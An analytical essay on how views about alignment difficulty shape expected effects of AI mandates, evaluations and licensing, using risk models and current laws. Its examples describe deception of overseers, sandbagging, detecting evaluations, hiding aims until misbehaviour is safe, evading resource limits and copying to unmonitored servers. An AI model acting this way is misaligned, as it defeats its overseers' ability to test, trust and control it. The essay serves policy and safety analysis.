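# How beliefs about alignment difficulty shape the expected effect of AI governance

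## The disagreement and the terms it uses

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies and agreements through which governments try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence might do. Part of the field deals with catastrophe, which in this debate usually means human extinction or a disaster on a comparable scale. Researchers and forecasters estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, and some also estimate how much a particular law would lower it. People who agree about the danger can still disagree widely about how much the law would reduce it.

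Suppose two experts both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and a legislature proposes requiring a government licence to train very powerful AI models. One expert thinks the law would lower the risk to 19%, and the other thinks 12%. They may disagree about how competent the licensing agency would be, or about whether developers abroad would carry on regardless. They may also have different disasters in mind. The first expert may expect a catastrophe because nobody, including the licensing agency, knows how to make a very powerful system do what its makers want. The second may expect companies in a hurry to skip precautions they could have taken, or criminals and hostile states to use a working system as a weapon, and a licensing agency could help prevent both.

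The general claim is that people who think most of the risk comes from unsolved alignment expect legal conditions on AI development to help little, while people who think it comes from racing and misuse expect them to help more. This is plausible, but it is about what people believe, so surveys can provide evidence against it.

### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment difficulty is how much time, effort and new understanding it would take to align very capable AI. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. An aligned system can still be misused, since one that designs a pathogen for a terrorist is doing what its user intends. Racing is competition between developers or states that rewards speed over caution.

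A catastrophe in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions can happen for two reasons, and the difference matters for policy. Unsolved-alignment risk is the part of the probability of such a catastrophe that comes from nobody knowing how to align the system. Skipped-safety risk is the part that comes from developers not applying safety methods that exist, or that they could have had with more time.

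A mandate is a legal duty that lets development continue under conditions, such as holding a licence, reporting to government or undergoing an evaluation. A moratorium is an enforced halt to AI development above some level of capability. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, guessed after the American midterm elections of November 2026 that campaigners for a halt would rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence". Other proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a developer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would be violating such a pause. Lorica is a self-described sceptic of new regulation, but the question is fair for supporters too, because nobody can estimate the effect of a halt without knowing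 which activities it covers.

Some proposals are borderline. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic was pitching Congress a draft bill that would let a federal judge suspend a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the judge could do so if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The bill belongs with the mandates because such an order would stop one model and leave everyone else free to continue.

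The policy effect of a measure is the catastrophe probability without it minus the probability with it, in percentage points. For the two experts above, the policy effects are 1 point and 8 points. A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some event or policy occurs, such as "15%, if Congress passes a licensing law by 2028". Subtracting one conditional forecast from another does not always give the policy effect. Wiblin thinks it will probably take another shocking AI incident to win over the president or to build a majority in Congress large enough to override his veto. If he is right, a strict law will probably pass only when something alarming has just happened. A forecaster who believes the law itself helps might then still give a higher probability of catastrophe if it passes than if it doesn't.

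A crux is a belief that would change a person's answer to the disputed question if it changed. Suppose the expert who said 19% learned that a reliable test for dangerous systems already existed and that companies were not running it. If the expert then lowered the estimate for the licensing law to 12%, the belief that no such test existed was a crux. An estimate that stayed at 19% would mean the expert's objection had another basis, perhaps a low opinion of regulators.

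### Mandates in law

Legislatures have already enacted mandates of several kinds, and it helps to know what they contain before asking what they would achieve.

The EU AI Act contains an evaluation mandate. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, its AI Office can request access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, fine the provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The office says it prefers to start with informal compliance talks.

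The reporting provision of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours. The listed incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The act counts a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below what forecasters have in mind when they say 20%.

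California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires incident reports, as well as published safety frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the idea is for companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies gain the means to check the companies' claims. On this account, much of the law's value lies in the information it gives lawmakers for writing the next one.

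Illinois has gone further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act, which includes following the safety framework it wrote for itself. The act does not require the auditor to test the model, so a company could pass by scrupulously following a framework that is technically useless.

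There is no American example of a licence for frontier AI. New York and Illinois require registration. Both forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people, and neither state makes filing conditional on a finding that the model is safe. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece of October 2026, complains that the United States has no licensing of frontier AI, no mandatory independent testing before deployment and no legal authority to halt a dangerous activity in advance. Export controls do give the government at least one way to intervene, though Congress did not design them for this purpose. They forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and the government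 lifted them on 30 June, as The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Bills in Congress would add pre-deployment evaluations and shutdown powers, but Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, noted in November 2026 that none had become law.

The two experts are estimating the effect of a law that their country does not have, so each must imagine its contents. If one imagines a registration requirement and the other imagines a regulator that refuses permission until a model passes demanding tests, they could report very different policy effects while agreeing about everything else.

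### Ten levels of alignment difficulty

"Alignment is hard" can mean anything from "it takes careful engineering" to "it cannot be done". The most detailed scale of these meanings is Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), which builds on an informal scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Martin defines each level by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. Higher levels need stronger techniques.

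| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special, as long as developers do not train the system towards bad goals |
| 2 | Human feedback: people rate the system's behaviour and training reinforces what they rate highly |
| 3 | Human feedback plus AI-generated feedback to cover unusual cases (constitutional AI) |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI tools help people supervise work they could not check unaided |
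| 5 | Scalable oversight, improved by research that AI systems carry out |
| 6 | Oversight that also looks inside the model for signs of deception (interpretability) |
| 7 | Risky experiments on contained systems that defeat all the methods above |
| 8 | Theory that researchers work out in advance, because experiments come too late or are too dangerous |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
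| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The follow-up essay, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), illustrates the levels with examples. At levels 1 to 3, failures resemble software bugs. In one real case, an automated research agent's objective was to complete research, with no constraint on the resources it used. The agent tried to get around limits on its processor time and to download unauthorised software libraries. It did not exploit blind spots in its supervision, and the behaviour was detected. Quick patches usually work at these levels if developers apply them consistently, so the main danger is carelessness.

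In the middle of the scale, good behaviour is no longer good evidence that a system is aligned. One example in the essay, at level 4 or 5, is an assistant called Helper with an excellent record of truthfulness. A user asks it whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, which no human expert can answer. The true answer is yes, but the overseer would prefer no, and nobody will be able to check for a long time. Helper answers no, because its training rewarded pleasing answers whenever a lie would not be detected immediately. The example at level 6 is Planner, a factory scheduling system that produces excellent schedules while searching the factory's network for a way to seize more computers. Planner passes up small opportunities and waits for one that is certain to succeed, so it behaves well in tests that give it a chance to misbehave.

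At levels 8 to 10, success in aligning weaker systems doesn't show whether the same methods will work on stronger ones. The essay's fictional AGI Corp spends years removing deceptive behaviour from systems up to human-level intelligence, then applies the same methods to its most advanced system. That system still adopts a deceptive goal but conceals it better, and the company finds out only after deployment.

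In 2024 the essay reported no failures of level 4 or above outside deliberate tests. The closest case was an experiment in which the evaluation group Apollo Research told OpenAI's o1-preview model to pursue a given goal above everything else. In one scenario the model reasoned that it should choose the answer that would get it deployed, so that it could work towards its goal afterwards. The essay treats this as limited evidence, since the testers had set up the situation and left out many ordinary safeguards. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reported that models had since exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Unauthorised access alone doesn't show which level we are in, because the research agent at the easy end of the scale also broke rules in pursuit of a crude objective. Concealment would distinguish a middle level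 from an easy one.

The scale ranks levels of difficulty but doesn't measure the distance between them. Martin suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, so an expert at level 8 is not twice as pessimistic as one at level 4. Most people spread their probability across the levels. The follow-up essay sketches a typical AI company as thinking alignment is probably easy but could be extremely difficult, and many advocates of a pause as putting most of their probability at the hard end. Some researchers put their probability at both ends and little in between.

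Where someone places the problem on the scale also depends on how powerful they think the aligned system has to be. Martin counts a technique as good enough if it aligns a system that can reduce the remaining danger, for instance by doing alignment research. Someone who thinks a modest system could do this will place the problem lower on the scale than someone who thinks only a superintelligence could, even if they agree on how hard each system is to align.

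### Three beliefs that people run together

The scale measures technical difficulty. Martin says in a footnote that it does not measure how hard it is to get through the arrival of AI safely overall. The distinction matters because people at the same level on the scale can still differ in at least two other beliefs.

Martin gives a reason to expect misalignment's share of total risk to rise with alignment difficulty. The danger that people will misuse an aligned transformative system is the same however hard the system was to align, so misuse accounts for a larger share of the risk when alignment is easy. This reasoning is sound, but it only shows which way the share moves for a person whose other beliefs stay fixed. Two experts who both choose difficulty level 5 and put total risk at 20% can still divide that risk differently. One may fear engineered pandemics and assign 15 of the 20 percentage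 points to misuse, while the other trusts biological defences and assigns 2. Competition further complicates the division, because developers under commercial pressure might knowingly hand decisions to systems that pursue crude targets. The follow-up essay, which raises this possibility, does not classify it as an alignment failure, since the systems would be doing what their developers chose.

The other belief is about whether a misalignment catastrophe would happen because developers don't know how to prevent it or because they are unwilling to use what they know. Wiblin is among the experts most worried about misalignment. He thinks that without a slowdown, companies will more likely than not build superintelligent machines that are misaligned and able to hide it. Yet he wants government to slow the race while models are around human level, so that companies can test their systems, check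 the systems' work and improve their alignment techniques. He evidently thinks that the extra time would make AI a good deal safer, and that companies will not get it without a rule. Much of the danger he describes is therefore skipped-safety risk.

Whether the problem is missing knowledge or unwillingness depends partly on how long the knowledge would take to acquire. If six more months of work would produce an adequate method and a company launches anyway, the problem is unwillingness. If decades of intense research might not be enough, as Martin says of the pessimistic scenarios, then it is hard to blame the company's haste. Between these cases, difficulty can itself create unwillingness. According to the follow-up essay, the cost of both developing and verifying alignment will rise steeply with each level of difficulty, until most institutions cannot afford thorough work. A company in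 a race will also be tempted to skip a method that works but delays launch by a year.

So an expert's level on the scale does not determine what that expert should expect from a mandate. Two experts might both choose level 6 and think that nearly all the risk comes from misaligned systems, but still disagree about a law that requires companies to use interpretability tools. The law looks very valuable to an expert who thinks that tools good enough to expose a system like Planner will exist, but that hurried companies will not use them. An expert who thinks the tools will not exist when companies need them should expect the law to do very little.

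## How the cause of the risk sets the estimated effect of a policy

An expert who estimates a law's effect on catastrophe risk calculates, often informally, how much of the risk comes from each cause and how much of each part the law would remove. Many laws work, if at all, by giving developers more time to make a system safe, so the expert must also estimate the value of that time, which depends on how hard they think alignment is. Both calculations are simple, and they show that a mandate often has a smaller effect when alignment is harder, but not always.

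### Dividing the risk by cause

Let U be unsolved-alignment risk, S skipped-safety risk and M misuse risk, all in percentage points, so that the total risk is U + S + M. If a policy removes the fractions u, s and m of these parts, then

policy effect = uU + sS + mM

The sum has no separate term for racing, which many people would name among the main causes of danger, because racing adds to the risk through the other three terms. It makes a company more likely to skip a test, which adds to S. It brings very capable systems forward, so researchers have less time to find a method that works, which adds to U. It can also put powerful models in many hands before anyone has secured them, which adds to M. A fourth term for racing would count a catastrophe twice if it happened because a hurried company skipped a test. The sum still includes the effect of a policy that slows a race, because the policy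 removes larger fractions of S, U and M.

Suppose a mandate requires developers to test their models for dangerous behaviour, fix what they find and protect the models from theft. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that it removes 5% of the risk from unsolved alignment, 50% of the risk from skipped safety measures and 40% of the risk from misuse. Two experts accept these fractions and each put the total risk at 20%, but they divide the 20 percentage points differently among the three causes.

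| Part of the risk | Fraction removed | Expert who blames unsolved alignment | Expert who blames haste and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved alignment | 5% | 16 points, falls by 0.8 | 2 points, falls by 0.1 |
| Skipped safety | 50% | 2 points, falls by 1.0 | 9 points, falls by 4.5 |
| Misuse | 40% | 2 points, falls by 0.8 | 9 points, falls by 3.6 |
| Total | | 20 points, falls by 2.6 | 20 points, falls by 8.2 |

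The expert who blames unsolved alignment expects the mandate to lower the risk from 20% to 17.4%, while the other expects it to fall to 11.8%. They differ only in how they divide the risk among its causes. The gap between their estimates is nearly as wide as the one between the imaginary experts who expected a licensing law to lower the risk to 19% and 12%. With the fractions used here, however, an expert would estimate 19% only by blaming unsolved alignment for all 20 points. An expert who gives that estimate and also worries about misuse must think the mandate is less effective than these fractions assume.

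In relative terms, the mandate removes 13% of the risk for the first expert and 41% for the second. Relative figures add nothing to the comparison when two people start from the same total, but when their totals differ, the absolute and relative reductions can rank their estimates in opposite orders. For example, a pessimist might put the total at 60% and divide it in the same proportions as the first expert (48/6/6), while an optimist puts it at 10% and divides it 1/4.5/4.5. The mandate lowers the pessimist's total by 7.8 points, or 13%, and the optimist's by 4.1 points, or 41%. The pessimist therefore expects almost twice the reduction in points but a much smaller relative reduction.

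The reduction in percentage points shows how much safer the world would be, which matters when a legislature weighs a law's benefit against its cost. The relative reduction is better for finding out how well someone thinks the law works. A survey that reported only percentage points could make the people with the least confidence in mandates look like their strongest supporters.

The example assumes the fractions, and its result depends heavily on the 5%. An expert who thought a year's delay would probably produce a working alignment method would use a much higher figure. To see where such a figure might come from, we need to look at time.

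### Time against an unknown difficulty

Let D be the number of years of safety work needed to align very capable AI, and let T be the number of years of safety work that developers complete before they build it. Alignment succeeds if T is at least D. Nobody knows D, so a forecaster gives it a probability distribution. F(T) is the probability that D is T or less, which is the forecaster's estimated chance of success with T years of work. A policy that increases T from T0 to T1 therefore raises the estimated chance of success by F(T1) minus F(T0).

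As an example, suppose D follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. This suits a quantity that people might get wrong by a factor of three rather than by three years. The distribution has a median and a width, sigma. With a sigma of 1, the forecaster is about 68% sure that the true difficulty is within a factor of 2.7 of the median. The probability that D is at most T is F(T) = Φ(ln(T/median)/sigma), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

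Now suppose a mandate raises the time for safety work from three years to five.

| Median difficulty | Success with 3 years | Success with 5 years | Gain in points | Share of failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 86.4% | 94.6% | 8.2 | 60% |
| 2 years | 65.7% | 82.0% | 16.3 | 48% |
| 5 years | 30.5% | 50.0% | 19.5 | 28% |
| 10 years | 11.4% | 24.4% | 13.0 | 15% |
| 20 years | 2.9% | 8.3% | 5.4 | 6% |
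| 50 years | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.8 | 1% |

The gain is about 8 points at a median of one year, 20 points at five years and 1 point at fifty. If alignment is easy, developers will probably have solved it within three years anyway. If it is very hard, even five years will almost certainly be too few. The gain is largest for a forecaster who thinks the solution might well arrive between the third year and the fifth, and with these figures it peaks at a median of about 3.9 years. Harder alignment therefore makes the mandate more useful up to that peak and less useful beyond it. A forecaster who moves from a median of one year to a median of four, for example, should expect more from the mandate.

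The share of failures that the mandate prevents, shown in the last column, falls steadily as alignment gets harder. This matters for the original puzzle, which was about experts who agree on the probability of catastrophe. If they disagree about difficulty but agree on the total, they must also disagree about something that offsets it, such as how often an alignment failure would end in catastrophe. Suppose three experts all assign 10 percentage points to catastrophe from misaligned AI, but their median estimates of the difficulty are 1, 5 and 50 years. The mandate removes 60%, 28% and 1% of that risk, so they expect it to fall by 6, 2.8 and 0.1 points. For these experts, harder alignment always means a smaller effect. The peak appears among people whose totals differ because they disagree about difficulty, which describes many of the people who argue about AI.

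The gains in the table are changes in the chance of alignment. To turn them into a policy effect, an expert who thinks that half of all alignment failures would end in catastrophe should halve them, then add the mandate's effect on misuse.

Skipped-safety risk includes failures that developers could have avoided with more time, but the three-part division leaves open how much more. In the threshold model, the boundary between these failures and those that nobody knows how to prevent depends on how much time the policy can provide. For the expert with a median of five years, failure has a probability of 69.5% without the mandate, and two more years would reduce it by 19.5 percentage points. A longer delay would reduce it further. For a halt lasting decades, the peak would be at a much greater difficulty.

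### Where the threshold idea comes from

Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, set out the threshold idea in 2014. He wanted to know how to compare research problems whose difficulty we cannot estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as fusion power, Goldbach's conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. His version assumes, as a simplification, that a problem is completely solved once people have put an amount of resources D into it, and not solved at all before then.

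Cotton-Barratt suggested spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and y, the most that could plausibly be needed. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then ln(z/x)/ln(y/x), so every doubling of effort adds the same amount. If alignment might take anything from six months to 500 years, extending the time available from three years to five adds 7.4 percentage points to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that no real belief is perfectly flat, and that the approximation fails when we know that part of the job takes a fixed amount of time. For instance, if a safety test took four years to run, three years would not be enough, however easy the rest of the work turned out to be.

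Cotton-Barratt's rule of thumb is that a problem counts as one of unknown difficulty if we give no tenfold range, such as 2 to 20 years, more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. The forecasters in the table are much more certain than this, each giving about 75% to a single tenfold range. To meet the rule, sigma would have to be about 3 instead of 1. Medians of 1, 5 and 50 years would then give gains of about 6, 7 and 5 points, and the peak would almost disappear.

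Someone's best guess about how difficult alignment is should strongly affect their view of a mandate only if they are fairly confident in that guess. I think this is the most important qualification to the simple claim.

At the other extreme, a forecaster certain that alignment takes four years would expect the mandate to be decisive, while one certain that it takes six would expect the mandate to have no effect.

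In a follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt similarly found that the upper limit on difficulty enters the calculation only through a logarithm, so even a large error in it will rarely change the value of extra work by more than a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt adds that this no longer holds if the problem is probably impossible, or if we can be sure that nobody will solve it soon. People at the top of Martin's ten-level scale believe roughly that about alignment, so it is consistent for them to expect almost nothing from two more years.

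Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the idea to AI safety. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, each extra unit of work adds less when the total is already large. The median of eight estimates from researchers at his institute was that AI within 20 years was only 0.22 times as likely as AI in the following 50 years. Work aimed at the early case was still estimated to be about three times as valuable, mainly because the later case would receive perhaps ten times as much work. The same reasoning applies to time. On the flat logarithmic curve, going from 3 years to 5 is worth about three and a half times as much as going from 13 to 15. Two experts who agree on difficulty can therefore disagree about a mandate because one expects powerful AI much sooner.

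*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) instead assumes that the risk falls in a straight line. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. The problem would then take about 50 years to solve, and a two-year delay at any time before then would lower the risk by 2 points. If the problem took 100 years, the same delay would lower the risk by 1 point. The effect of a delay also peaks at an intermediate difficulty, although McAleese does not discuss this. Delaying superintelligence from year three to year five would lower the risk by 20 points if the problem took five years to solve, but would have no effect if it took three.

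The weakest part of McAleese's model is its assumption that progress is linear. He lists several factors that would make it nonlinear. Researchers will use up the easy ideas first, but their numbers are growing, and their work should become more relevant as they learn what kind of system the first superintelligence will be. He guesses that these factors roughly cancel out. He also says that the average rate of progress will be linear even if progress isn't, but any curve has an average slope, and a forecaster can't use it to tell how much progress would happen in two particular years.

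### Can the parts be separated?

Adding up the mandate's effects on the three parts of the risk works well when the total risk is small, but overstates the benefit when the total is large, because a world that escapes one catastrophe may soon meet another. Suppose an expert puts the total at 80%, with 70 points from unsolved alignment and 5 each from haste and misuse. With the fractions from the earlier example, the mandate removes 3.5 points of unsolved-alignment risk and 4.5 points of the other two, or 8 points altogether. If three-quarters of the worlds saved from haste or misuse later lose control of a system that nobody knew how to align, the 4.5 points shrink to about 1.1, and the total effect to 4.6. For an expert at 20%, the same correction would be much smaller. Experts who are very pessimistic about alignment therefore have a reason to discount the mandate's effect on haste and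 misuse, even if it works against both.

McAleese points out that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other disasters, so delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he calculates that asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, which is trivial next to the one point a year he expects alignment research to remove. Engineered pandemics and other future technologies add about 8% over the century. This added risk is more or less negligible for a two-year mandate, but not for a delay of many decades.

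### Does more time mean more safety?

The threshold model treats all years as equal, but a year in which 2,000 people work on alignment should achieve more than a year in which 200 do. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 essay, therefore measures work in person-years. It puts the work on AI safety and alignment so far at roughly 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a guess that 10% to 20% of the job is done. Together these figures imply a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years, though the guess about progress is very rough. If the field grew by a quarter each year, the fourth and fifth years would contain more work than the first three combined, and the mandate in the example would more than double the effort.

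However, more people might not help. The essay compares alignment with the Apollo programme, for which it counts more than 3 million person-years of rocketry, and with P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. Mathematicians have put only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP in 55 years, because few people can work on it and the solution may need an idea nobody has had. According to the essay, alignment is probably not like this. Someone who thinks it is should expect much of any extra time to be wasted.

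Developers may also fail to spend the time on safety. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even if alignment is easy there are obvious ways to fail, and its author fears that we will. Time counts towards T only if developers use it for safety work, so a mandate that produced two years of paperwork would leave T unchanged. Developers also have to recognise whether they have passed the threshold. A company with a system like Planner, which behaves well until it can safely misbehave, might wrongly believe that it had passed.

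Some published estimates suggest how much the use of time matters. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an accompanying comparison of policies, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated the time each policy would leave between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over, along with the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his figures.

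| Policy | Time | Chance of avoiding takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Race at close to full speed | about 1 year | 25% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% |
| Domestic regulation and measures such as export controls | about 1.5 years | 45% |
| Sabotage of China's AI programme | about 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| Verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% |

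Time explains only part of this. A lognormal curve through the first and last rows has a median of about 2.6 years and gives a 27% chance at 1.1 years, while Lifland's figure is 40%. Most of the 15-point improvement over a full-speed race must therefore come from what the leading company does with its lead, which makes it a reduction in skipped-safety risk. Domestic regulation and its accompanying measures add only 5 more points. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, so they are better evidence of his thinking than of what regulation would achieve.

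Even close collaborators disagree about how much risk would remain under an international slowdown. Lifland's 72% leaves a 28% chance of misaligned takeover. Rodriguez and Cox report that his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the same plan at roughly 15%. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, an earlier piece by another co-author, Greenblatt (2025), estimated a 7% takeover risk for a similar plan with ten years for safety work, and 75% if developers made almost no dedicated safety effort.

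### Does the policy change who builds first?

Both models leave out the possibility that a mandate slows one developer and lets another overtake it. McAleese gives a reason to worry about this even if a law binds everyone, which is that chips keep getting cheaper while developers wait. More groups can then afford to build a superintelligence, and the poorer ones may have no safety team.

The threshold model shows how much this matters. Suppose that without the mandate, a fairly careful company is certain to build the decisive system first, after three years of safety work. With the mandate, it does five years of safety work, but there is some chance that a rival builds the system first after doing only one. For a forecaster whose median estimate of alignment difficulty is one year of safety work, the mandate does more harm than good if that chance is above 18%. The break-even point rises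 to 44% at a median of five years and 77% at fifty. People who think alignment is easy should therefore worry most about a careless rival taking the lead, because they think the careful company would probably have succeeded. If alignment is very hard, the careful company would almost certainly have failed too, so losing its lead would make little difference.

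## What evaluation, reporting and licensing rules can do if alignment is unsolved

In the worked example, an expert who attributed 16 of 20 percentage points of risk to unsolved alignment expected a mandate to remove only 5% of those 16 points. Whether 5% is reasonable depends on how a rule could prevent a catastrophe when nobody knows how to align the system. An evaluation rule needs a test that reveals the danger, a reporting rule needs an agency that can understand a report and act on it in time, and a licensing rule needs a standard that safe systems meet and unsafe ones fail. Even if a rule exposes a dangerous system, somebody still has to make that system safe or keep everyone else from building one like it.

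### The evaluation chain

Suppose a law makes developers test their most capable models before release and lets a regulator block any model that fails. The law prevents a catastrophe only if it covers the dangerous system, the test reveals the danger, the regulator stops the release, and the developer then repairs the system before a rival releases one that is just as dangerous. The share of catastrophes from misaligned AI that the law prevents is a product of four numbers:

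share prevented = coverage × detection × stopping × repair

Each number after the first is a probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. Here are invented values for two experts who agree about coverage but not about alignment.

| Step | Expects very hard alignment | Expects moderate difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the law applies to the dangerous system | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Detection: the test reveals the danger | 0.2 | 0.7 |
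| Stopping: the regulator blocks the release | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Repair: the developer fixes the system before a rival replaces it | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Share prevented | about 3% | about 35% |

If both experts put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 16%, the pessimist expects the law to lower that probability by about 0.4 percentage points and the optimist expects it to lower it by about 5.6.

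Coverage depends mostly on how legislators draft the law, and stopping depends mostly on the regulator's powers and willingness to use them. Detection and repair depend much more on how difficult alignment is. On the harder levels of Martin's scale, a dangerous system behaves well under examination, and its developers don't know how to fix it even if they catch it. Detection and repair account for most of the gap between the experts' estimates. If the pessimist adopted only the optimist's figure for stopping, the share prevented would rise from 2.7% to 4.3%. Adopting the optimist's figures for detection and repair instead would raise it to 22%.

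The product also limits what better testing can achieve. Even with a perfect test and a regulator that always acted on the results, the pessimist would expect the law to prevent only 27% of these catastrophes, because coverage and repair would be unchanged. An expert who put repair at 0.05 would expect less than 5%.

### What a test can show

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the most systematic case for a low detection figure in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff have long regarded alignment as very hard. They accept that an evaluation can prove that a system has an ability. For example, a model that breaks into a test network can break into networks of that kind. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the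 testers may not have found the way to draw it out.

On one cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error in software. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions that surround a model. It exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A regulator who relied on the original result would have underestimated the model's ability by a factor of up to 20.

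When the worry is misuse, testers only need to draw out a model's abilities better than human attackers can. But a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out. It might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Developers can try to prevent this by training the model on the tested task to reveal what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think that could work for known types of software vulnerability, but not for a type of attack that humans have never thought of, because there are no examples to train on.

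A regulator would also need to know what the system is inclined to do with its abilities. One way to test this is a honeypot, a staged situation in which the system appears to have a chance to cause harm unobserved. A system that tries to cause harm is misaligned, but one that doesn't may be aligned or may have recognised the test. Michael Dickens (2026), who favours an international ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, writes in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* that models can increasingly detect when they are being evaluated.

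How far these objections lower the detection figure depends on how difficult alignment is. Ordinary monitoring caught the research agent at the easy end of Martin's scale, but it would miss Planner, the factory scheduler. Barnett and Thiergart limit their claim to the current approach of judging systems by their observed behaviour. Much of their argument would not apply to a tool that could find Planner's intentions inside the model. An expert who expects such tools to arrive in time can accept everything Barnett and Thiergart say about behavioural tests and still put detection at 0.7. The remaining dispute is about whether interpretability will advance fast enough, which a law can't settle.

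Tests may also find a danger too late. Several developers' safety frameworks assume a buffer between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability, so that developers can test today's model to learn whether it is safe to build a somewhat stronger one. But the buffer may be shorter than the interval between tests, or there may be no buffer if a single improvement produces both the warning sign and the dangerous ability. If the risk is misuse, a late discovery may still be good enough, because the developer can decline to release the model. But a misaligned system could cause a disaster during training or internal use, for instance by copying itself to a server that nobody monitors.

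A test before release would miss catastrophes that begin inside the company before then. If these made up a third of misalignment catastrophes, coverage in the example would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and the two shares of catastrophes prevented would fall from 2.7% to 1.8% and from 35% to 24%. A law that also required tests during training could recover some of the lost coverage.

### After a system fails the test

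In October 2023 the British government asked seven companies to set out their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit. Nate Soares reviewed the request and the answers in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He called evaluations "at least harmless" and sometimes useful. But he asked what the plan was if tests started to reveal danger and the leading companies said they could not proceed safely, while small research groups were not far behind. He did not expect the problems to be easy to fix.

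His question is about the repair factor, and the threshold model used earlier gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose a developer's system fails after three years of safety work, so three years were not enough. The nearest rival is one year behind, which gives the developer one more year to find a working method. The chance that it succeeds in that year is 39% for a forecaster whose median estimate of the difficulty is one year of work, 15% for a median of five years and 0.3% for a median of fifty.

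Even the first of these figures is well below the optimist's 0.7. On this model, a forecaster with a median of one year would need a lead of about 2.7 years to justify 0.7. The optimist must therefore be assuming more than a little extra time, perhaps that the developer can learn from the failed test what to fix, or that the regulator can hold back the developer's rivals too.

A developer can also appear to fix a system without doing so. Dickens warns that evaluations give companies a target to optimise for. If a company trained Planner until it passed, it might only have taught Planner to hide its search for computers more carefully. Regulators would then record a success even though the danger had become harder to detect.

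### What an agency can do with a report

An incident report can prevent a catastrophe directly only if a smaller incident happens early enough, somebody notices it, and the agency responds in time. Dickens ranks incident reporting below tests of dangerous capabilities because it relies more on luck. These conditions are harder to meet when a system hides its aims well, since its first visible incident could be the catastrophe.

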